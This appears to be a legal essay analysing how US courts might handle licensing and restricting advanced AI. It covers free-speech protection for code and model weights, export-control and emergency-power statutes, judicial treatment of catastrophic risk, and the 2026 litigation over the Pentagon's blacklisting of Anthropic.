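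In August 2025, prosecutors used that law to charge three former employees of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. One of them had left for the local branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. The prosecutors said he got former colleagues to share secrets about TSMC's newest manufacturing process so that Tokyo Electron could win orders for its machines. They sought a 14-year sentence for him. They were able to bring the charge even though Tokyo Electron is not state-owned and Japan has friendly relations with Taiwan.

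A law like this would avoid the main difficulty in Ding's case, because taking Google's files to build a business in Shanghai would meet its requirement of intended use abroad. But the Taiwanese law protects only technologies on a government list, so it would cover an AGI model's weights only if officials had listed them before the theft.

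## Does free speech protect code, weights and access to models?

The US First Amendment protects source code that people use to explain ideas. It may also protect some of a model's answers. No court seems to have decided whether it protects model weights. The strongest constitutional objection to licensing AI is that code and weights are speech, so requiring a licence would be a prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens), which US courts rarely allow.

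If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The test is easier to meet if the law has some other aim and restricts speech only incidentally. The law must then serve a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

Licensing also lets an official silence a critic by refusing a licence and giving a different reason. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the law allows the ban.

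### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the program or his paper about it. He sued, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the source code was speech and the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. That December, President Bill Clinton moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge new rules. He won again in August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

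In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function.

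The court then struck down the licensing rules because they lacked safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for a decision once an application reached the President, and courts could not review the final decision. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that most people want encryption code to keep their messages secret, not to read it, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than speaking.

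On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the majority's opinion, the court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). In January 2000 Commerce relaxed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code after notifying the government. Patel dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the new rules against Bernstein. Because the opinion was withdrawn, it is not a binding precedent, but its reasoning is still the fullest judicial argument against licensing code.

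Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence, but might need one to export the chapter electronically. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code even though most people can't read it, just as it protects musical scores. The court said national security can outweigh that protection, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. Commerce had changed its rules after the judges heard arguments, so the court sent the case back for reconsideration without deciding whether the government had met that test.

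### A program that opens locks

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit explained why code can deserve less protection than a book. Film studios had sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs so that people can copy them. The court accepted that a program is speech if it tells a human reader something. But it reasoned that, unlike a recipe, a program can produce results at a click, without anyone having to read and follow its instructions.

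The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it, which Congress can ban because it opens locks, regardless of the slogan. The judges therefore applied the more lenient test and upheld an order against posting the program. The defendants did not appeal to the Supreme Court, so the decision stands.

*Corley* is the government's best precedent for restricting dangerous code. It doesn't fully resolve the objection to licences, though, because Congress had banned programs like DeCSS outright, so no official decided who could publish them.

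### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a group that promotes access to firearms, began posting files for 3D-printed guns in 2012. In May 2013, the State Department wrote to the group that posting the files might be an unlicensed export. The group took them down and later sued.

In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the export rules while the case continued. It thought the public interest in keeping weapons data from foreign enemies outweighed Defense Distributed's interest in its constitutional rights, and did not decide whether the group was likely to win. Copies of the group's files stayed on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, throughout. When the full court declined to rehear the case, dissenting judges complained that the panel had treated "national security" as "a magic spell".

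In April 2018 the government was still telling the trial court that the case concerned its ability to keep weapons from terrorists. Later that month it reached a tentative settlement, and in July it removed the files from the Munitions List. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued within days. In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington cancelled the removal because the department had not followed the required procedures or explained its reversal. That ruling concerned administrative law, not free speech. In a related case in 2021, the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review such removals.

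By then the government had written new rules that moved control of most gun files to the Commerce Department. Under *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* in the Federal Register, anyone who wants to post a file that a 3D printer can turn into a gun with little further work now needs a BIS licence. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a federal judge in the Western District of Texas dismissed the group's claims against the State Department's rules because those rules no longer covered its files. Ten years after the first letter, no court had made a final ruling on whether the federal government could require the licence.

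The group has had a clearer answer about state law. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give code for printing guns to anyone except licensed manufacturers, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. The Third Circuit rejected the group's challenge on 12 February in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court accepted that code can be protected speech but said the group had not alleged enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

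Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further evidence of expression. As of 5 December, the Court does not appear to have decided whether to hear the case.

### Republishing what is already public

Stagg, a law firm that specialises in export controls, wanted to show examples of military technical data at conferences, using only material from bookstores and libraries. But the State Department had said in 2013 that combining public data could create something new and controlled, and in 2015 that data released without permission was not in the public domain.

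In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit held that the ITAR clearly requires no licence for published information available through the channels listed in the regulations, even if the government never approved its release. Merely combining such information does not change that. Because Stagg didn't need a licence, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the licensing rules were constitutional.

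The decision would help someone who reposts weights that are already public more than the lab that first releases them. The court didn't decide which internet sources count as public domain. It said that changing the technical content of public data can require a licence. By analogy, combining published designs in one document wouldn't normally require a licence, but a model that improved one of those designs might produce controlled data.

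### Why there are so few final answers

In the encryption and gun-file cases, officials moved responsibility to another agency, relaxed the rule or settled before a court could give a final judgment on the federal licence requirement. In *Stagg* the judges avoided the free speech question by interpreting the regulations. These outcomes may all have been sensible for the people involved, since Bernstein and Junger mostly wanted to publish their code.

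But the government can use a doubtful licence requirement for years and drop it when a court seems likely to strike it down. Courts sometimes continue with a case if they suspect a defendant has stopped the disputed conduct only to avoid losing. The Texas judge did not suspect this in the gun-file case, partly because courts presume officials change rules in good faith. An AI lab would face the same difficulty with less time, because its model might be obsolete before an appeals court heard the case. The lab's customers might also drop their own suits once they got the model back, as Legion did.

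### Publishing, sending and selling

Suppose the Commerce Department required a licence to export any model that could carry out major cyberattacks by itself, and defined "export" to include publishing the model's weights and selling foreigners access to it.

A lab that wanted to publish its weights would have the best free speech claim, because it would be addressing the public. The EAR does not cover published weights today, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes First Amendment protection for code as a real barrier to restricting them. The barrier is probably lower than the post suggests. The EAR's exclusion for published material is a regulation, and Commerce has already narrowed it for gun files and could try to do the same for weights.

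The government would cite *Corley* and say it was restricting what the weights can do, not any idea in them. Preventing cyberattacks is also a stronger reason for a restriction than preventing people from copying films, as in *Corley*. The lab would have a better argument against the licensing procedure. ECRA still exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, and an official can refuse a licence on broad national security grounds, so the system has some of the defects that the *Bernstein* majority criticised. An "is-informed" letter issued without criteria or a hearing would be especially hard to defend.

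A paper explaining how to train the same model would be much better protected, even if a reader could use it to build AGI. To stop its publication, the government would normally have to prove that publishing it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. The government rarely succeeds, though in 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

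If the lab instead sold the weights privately to a company in Shanghai, its claim would be weaker. The First Amendment can protect private messages, and the *Bernstein* majority thought that Americans had a right to speak to foreigners as well as to each other. But the buyer wants a working system, and the contract probably forbids the buyer from showing anyone the weights. The sale looks like Nelson's example of supplying a tool. An American researcher who sent weights to a colleague in Toronto for research on how the model represents ideas would have a better argument, although the file might be identical.

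Answers sold through an interface look more like ordinary speech, because people read them. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) defends this view with two Supreme Court doctrines. The first is that Americans have a right to receive ideas, whatever their source. The second comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Court protected the choices social media companies make when they select and arrange posts. Barthold compares these to an AI company's choices about training data and safeguards.

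The right to receive ideas would help Americans if the government cut them off from a model. It would not directly help a Canadian programmer in Toronto, because foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. The lab would have to rely on its own right to speak to the programmer and explain how it is speaking when nobody at the lab chose or even saw the model's answer. Barthold's comparison is reasonable when a lab trains its model to express a particular outlook, but less convincing when the model writes a few hundred lines of payroll code.

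The objection is even weaker when no human reads the answer. *Corley* discussed an earlier case about software that gave investors instructions for buying and selling currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow the instructions mechanically, and the court in that case held that instructions sold for that use were not protected. An AI agent that sends commands straight to a power station's computers would be in a similar position.

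The free speech objection is weakest against a licence for training. A lab that trains a model and shows it to nobody hasn't yet communicated anything. It could still argue that the licence restricts equipment people use to speak, as a licence for printing presses would. The *Bernstein* majority distinguished licences aimed at expression from general rules such as building permits. A permit for every large data centre would be a general rule, but a licence only for language models would be easier to challenge.

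### Do weights express anything?

The case against protecting weights is that programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes weights or can read them. Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, so the reasoning about source code doesn't apply to them. The *Bernstein* majority declined to say whether even object code was expressive enough to be protected.

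The fact that people can't read weights doesn't by itself rule out protecting them as speech. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, but the government couldn't ban a protest song by claiming to ban only the file. A lab could argue that its weights similarly store its choices about what the model should know and value. Another article in Lawfare, written after *Moody*, argues that courts should apply the strictest test to rules aimed at language models.

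The comparison with music fails in one respect, because a music player reproduces the song the musician recorded, while a model writes new text that its developers never saw. The weights express the developers' choices only loosely, and those choices have little to do with why a government would want to control a model that can break into computers.

A second argument is that researchers do learn from weights. They use software to find which numbers respond to a particular idea, then change those numbers to see what the model does. Published weights convey information to these researchers, who could not do the same experiments without them. This seems the better argument, but it supports protection for studying weights more than for using them.

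The outcome also depends on evidence. Bernstein won partly because experts testified about how cryptographers use code and the government did not rebut them, while Defense Distributed lost in New Jersey because it had alleged too few facts. A lab that challenged a licence requirement would need testimony from interpretability researchers as well as a general claim that code is speech. Even then, a court could accept that weights sometimes express something and still uphold a narrow rule about their dangerous capabilities.

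### Building the safeguards in anyway

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published on 28 October, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, which Vagle accepts is unclear.

A law based on the *Freedman* safeguards might specify which abilities make a model require a license and give the agency 30 days to test it. To stop publication after that, the agency would have to ask a judge and prove the danger. BIS currently must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the President has no deadline.

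The safeguards are a sensible precaution. They would give the licensing system a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech. If courts decide otherwise, the government will have lost some time but gained a fairer procedure. The safeguards would also make it harder for officials to use a licence to punish an uncooperative lab.

The safeguards required by *Freedman* would cause problems in an emergency. A judge might have to assess secret evidence about an unfamiliar model within days, and if the judge wrongly allowed publication, nobody could recall the weights. The government could briefly delay publication while a court considered the case, which would help, but it would still carry the burden of proof when experts disagreed about the danger.

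### A limit on emergency powers that carries over to ECRA

In 1988, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which removed the president's power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress broadened the exemption in 1994 to cover these materials in any format or medium.

In 2020, President Trump used emergency powers to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the amendment covers the informational materials that users were exchanging. President Joe Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, before the appeals courts ruled.

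An AI company could argue that a ban on sending answers abroad under the same act is unlawful for that reason. But the Treasury, which runs most sanctions, limits the exemption to material that already exists at the time of the deal. A published collection of a model's answers would qualify more easily than an answer the model has yet to write. Trained weights already exist, but the company would have to show that they are information rather than a software product. Some sanctions rules exclude software subject to the EAR from the exemption.

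The amendment also limits Commerce when it acts under ECRA. Section 4813(b) of Title 50 bars the government from using ECRA to control exports of items that the emergency act exempts, including informational materials. A lab could therefore argue that Commerce had no power to require a licence for its model's weights or answers, but it would have to show that they counted as informational materials.

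Commerce's best reply is that the amendment has an exception for materials controlled for national security under the Export Administration Act of 1979, and for some of those controlled to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. Congress replaced most of that act with ECRA in 2018, so it is unclear how far the exception covers a new control on AI. Commerce could argue that the exception includes similar controls under ECRA, and the lab could answer that the government never controlled model weights under the old act.

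Harvard Law Review points out that the EAR's exclusion for published software reflects the same respect for free access to information. But Commerce can change that exclusion on its own, whereas only Congress can repeal the Berman Amendment. If Commerce removed published weights from the exclusion, a lab could still invoke the Berman Amendment through ECRA, and the First Amendment if that argument failed.

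## How would courts weigh the scale of what AGI might do?

Judges have treated the size of a possible harm both as a reason to let the government act early and as a reason to demand clearer permission from Congress. They would probably give a lot of deference to officials enforcing a statute that Congress wrote to govern AGI, and less to an agency stretching an old law to cover it. A private citizen who sued to stop a lab from causing a global catastrophe would probably lose before the judge considered whether the danger was real.

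### Discounting a disaster by its improbability

In 1948, prosecutors charged Communist Party leaders with conspiring to advocate revolution. The leaders had not attempted one, so the courts had to decide how much danger there must be before the government may punish speech. Under the existing test, the words had to create a "clear and present danger".

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted a formula from Learned Hand, who had heard the case as an appeals court judge. Under this formula, a court should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech. Hand had been trying to work out how long a government that discovers a conspiracy must wait before acting, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United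 States*. Vinson answered that it need not wait until the plotters are about to strike and can act even if they would probably fail.

Read literally, the formula justifies a restriction when P × L is greater than B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is its size and B is the burden of the restriction in the same units. Suppose a court thinks a ban is justified if it would prevent more than ten expected deaths. If a plot would kill 1,000 people, the ban is justified once the plot has more than a 1% chance of succeeding. If an AI system might kill all 8 billion people alive, the ban is justified once the chance of that exceeds one in 800 million.

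Almost any feared catastrophe would pass that test. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far above the limit of ten, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight, just below it. The case would depend on which probability was right, and no expert witness could reliably tell a judge that. A lab could also use the formula in its own defence. If its model had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, banning the model would also result in 8,000 expected deaths.

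Vinson didn't intend the formula to work like this. He conceded that it was "not a neat, mathematical formulary", and he applied it to defendants who, the jury found, intended to overthrow the government as soon as they could, whereas most AI executives who talk about catastrophe say they want to avoid it. But he also held that the judge, not the jury, decides whether the danger is great enough. If courts ever revived the formula, one judge might have to estimate the odds of an AI takeover.

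The Supreme Court has since stopped applying the formula to people who advocate crime. Since *Brandenburg*, the lawless action has had to be imminent and likely, so the size of a harm no longer makes up for its remoteness. Courts still use Hand's words in other areas. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court used them to review an order that stopped reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession. It struck the order down, partly because the trial judge had only speculated about how publicity would affect jurors. Judges who still use the formula evidently want some proof of how likely the harm is, however serious it would be.

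### The article about the hydrogen bomb

The most useful precedent for a technology that could kill everyone is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren ordered it not to publish the technical parts.

Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because building one requires a large industry and many capable scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had one at the time, and Warren wrote that a few years' delay can matter a great deal in history.

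His main argument was that wrongly allowing the article would be worse than wrongly stopping it. If he wrongly stopped it, he would seriously violate the freedom of the press, but a higher court could correct him. Nobody could correct the opposite mistake, which could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference a "disparity of risk".

This argument suits AI better than Hand's formula because it depends on whether the harm can be undone. A lab that must delay publishing its weights for six months can still publish them later, but it can't get them back once they're published. The argument applies less clearly to a ban on training, because if a rival state built AGI during the ban, the lost time might be as irreversible as a leak.

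The argument also shares the formula's weakness, because Warren never said how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war. If the worst conceivable mistake always decided the case, judges could suppress almost any research in biology or computing.

Two facts of the case limit how far Warren's reasoning extends. He had evidence that the article contained secrets, including an affidavit from Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading nuclear physicists. He also had the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of bomb design data. Warren called the statute the "most vital difference" between Morland's article and the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish. A judge who wanted to follow Warren in an AI case could cite the disparity of risk but would have no comparable statute.

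A judge would also have trouble finding neutral advice. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. The scientists in his case at least agreed on how a hydrogen bomb works, whereas researchers don't agree on how AGI would work or whether it would be dangerous.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that "the secret is out", according to a later opinion in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The order stayed in force until September, when a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that described much of the same design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive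 Inc*. No appeals court ever ruled on Warren's reasoning. The case also showed that such orders are useful only while nobody else can publish the same thing. An order against one AI lab would achieve little if a lab in another country released an equally capable model a month later.

### How much do judges trust officials about danger?

The government would rarely have to prove in court that an AI system was as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb. When officials predict a threat to national security, judges usually accept predictions that they would question in other cases.

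In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group of Americans wanted to teach two foreign organisations how to settle disputes peacefully. The State Department had designated both organisations as terrorist, and a federal law makes it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, even for peaceful training like this. Officials had argued that any help could free up a group's resources for violence or make the group look respectable. The Court didn't require proof that lessons of this kind had done either. It said the government often has to act on informed judgement before it has hard evidence, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess it.

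The Court took a similar approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it unanimously upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The government feared that China could use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans. TikTok called this speculation, but the justices gave substantial weight to the government's "informed judgment". They also said that their ruling was narrow and that they were being cautious because the case involved new technologies with "transformative capabilities".

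If Congress passed a law requiring a licence to give frontier weights to a Chinese company, *TikTok* would be a strong precedent for it. The government could probably defend the law without showing that any Chinese company had yet misused a model.

The two cases are less helpful to officials who want to control an American lab on their own authority. Congress wrote both laws and specifically considered the danger, whereas Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 with a letter. Both laws also concerned foreign organisations, so the cases differ greatly from one involving a Nevada lab with no foreign customers. In *Holder* the Court expressly declined to say that Congress could impose the same ban on helping domestic groups, and it emphasised that Americans could still say what they liked independently of the foreign groups.

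### Why a bigger danger needs a clearer law

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. He had been convicted under a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles between states, which covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle" that didn't run on rails. An aeroplane is self-propelled and doesn't run on rails, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "vehicle" makes people think of something that moves on land. He reasoned that a criminal law must give people fair warning in words they commonly understand. Congress later added aircraft to the law.

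A defence lawyer would cite *McBoyle* if a prosecutor argued that a training run was "levying war" or that a cluster of AI agents was an "assemblage of men". Stealing an aeroplane was at least as serious as stealing a car, but that didn't bring it within the vehicle-theft statute. Courts still follow the rule of lenity, under which they resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule doesn't protect someone whose conduct clearly fits the statute's words. A founder who sends armed drones against the army is using force, even though drones didn't exist when Congress wrote the sedition law.

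Agencies have also lost some of their freedom to interpret the statutes they enforce. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claims that answering a foreigner's prompt is an "export", a judge no longer has to accept that reading just because it is reasonable.

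*Loper Bright* would help an AI company less than it seems to. The Court based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly doesn't apply to export decisions under ECRA. The company could still claim that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Court compared that kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds. *Loper Bright* also allows Congress to give an agency discretion, and ECRA probably does so when it refers to technologies "essential to the national security".

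The major questions doctrine is the clearest example of scale weakening the government's legal position. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move much of the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court didn't think Congress had given the agency such an important decision through a vague and rarely used part of the Clean Air Act.

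Officials who want to stop an AGI project under an existing law would therefore face an awkward choice. To persuade a judge that the danger justifies the order, they would want to say that AGI could transform the economy or bring down a government. But the more convincingly they said this, the more easily the lab could argue that Congress must have meant to decide the matter itself. An order under the Defense Production Act to leave a data centre idle would be especially vulnerable to that argument.

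Export controls are safer, since Congress plainly gave Commerce the power to restrict exports for national security. Requiring a licence to send model weights to China is an ordinary use of that power. A rule that banned every foreigner from using the most capable models would look more like a major question, particularly if it also forced companies to shut the models down for Americans.

Until 2026 it was unclear whether the major questions doctrine applied to emergencies and foreign affairs. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency, to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the doctrine and saw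 no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

The ruling therefore makes it harder for a president to declare an AI emergency and claim new powers under an old statute, but it doesn't settle whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Its effect on AI controls is also limited because it concerned tariffs, which are taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The emergency act expressly allows a president to prohibit certain exports. Its text would therefore support a ban on exporting weights better than it supported a tariff, although a lab could still invoke the exemption for informational materials. The act would be of little use against a purely domestic training run,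 because it covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

### Two courts on the Pentagon's blacklist

The litigation over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how judges handle national security claims about a frontier lab, although it concerns whom the government buys from rather than what a lab may build. Two courts considered largely the same events in 2026, and one was far more willing than the other to accept the government's account of the risk.

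After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

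In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security but found almost nothing to defer to. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Officials first claimed that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivering them, then backed away from the claim. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Their only remaining reason was that they didn't trust a company that criticised them in the press.

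The government's conduct also contradicted its claim that Anthropic was a danger. Hegseth had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that the company was essential to national security. Shortly after the designation, the Pentagon told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, so it doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

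The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This resembles Warren's disparity of risk, because the judges thought a mistake against the Pentagon could do much more harm than the financial loss Anthropic would suffer from a mistake against it.

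In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

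The main legal dispute was over the word "manipulate". The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design, and that the statute doesn't require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 is worded differently.

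Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

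Henderson's reading seems better. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading any of them could become a supply-chain risk by disagreeing with the Pentagon about which requests to refuse. The statute puts "manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally interpret a general word by the specific ones before it. But the majority was reasonable to worry about whether an army can rely on its software. It makes little difference to a soldier whether the software fails because its developer was malicious or because its developer had moral objections. The Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

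Both rulings remain in effect. Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but some time after the September ruling, the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* said there had been no further action in that case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have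 decided by 5 December whether to do so.

Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's statements about the threats frontier models pose. Other labs that warn the public about their technology could face the same tactic, because the government can use their warnings as evidence that the technology is dangerous enough to control.

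### Suing to prevent the end of the world

Private citizens have already asked a US court to stop a scientific project they thought might destroy the planet. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was completing near Geneva. They feared it could create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

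In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), the judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether Sancho and Wagner were right. They had relied on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. The United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and didn't control it, so the judge held that it wasn't a major federal project. In 2010 an appeals court agreed that the case should end, because a speculative fear of future harm doesn't give anyone the right to sue.

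Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year and addressed scale more directly. It held that a complainant must give a coherent account of how the alleged harm could happen, however large the harm, even if it is the destruction of the Earth. General distrust of physicists was not enough. This requirement is a sensible answer to Hand's formula, since without it anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster.

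Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought the American courts had avoided the hard part, and in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) he asked what a judge should do if such a case got past the procedural obstacles. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work when one possible outcome is the end of humanity. Expert evidence is also a problem, because nearly everybody who understands the physics works in the field and wants the experiment to go ahead. Johnson proposed that judges who can't check the science examine the people and institutions behind the safety argument. A judge can ask whether the scientists have changed their explanation of why the experiment is safe, whether they would lose their careers by objecting, and whether the organisation that assessed the risk is also running the experiment.

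These questions apply well to AI because the labs do much of their own safety testing, and their employees often own shares that would lose value if a court stopped the work. An AI case would be stronger than the collider case in one respect, because several heads of AI labs have said publicly that their technology might cause a catastrophe, whereas CERN's physicists insisted that their machine was safe.

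### Who could bring the case?

A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A substantial risk can be enough. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a decision to allow more use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The decision gave each person about a one-in-200,000 chance of getting skin cancer. At that rate, two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably fall ill, and an appeals court held that the group could sue.

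That precedent seems to help someone who fears AGI, since many researchers think the risk of catastrophe is far higher than one in 200,000. But the judges in the pesticide case could rely on measurements of how ultraviolet light causes cancer, while estimates of AI risk are mostly opinions about an event that has never happened. The plaintiff would also have to connect the risk to one lab. If five companies are close to AGI, the defendant will argue that stopping one of them would leave the world in nearly the same danger, so the court couldn't remedy the injury. The case would be weaker still because everyone on Earth would share the harm, and federal judges tend to leave such complaints to Congress.

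A state government could avoid part of this by suing in its own courts for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as health or safety. Courts can stop a nuisance before anyone gets hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site built above an old coal mine and ordered the company to dig up the waste. No disaster had occurred, but experts testified that the ground was sinking and that the chemicals could leak or explode. One judge added that a court should accept a lower probability of harm if the harm would be severe, which is the same idea Hand applied to speech.

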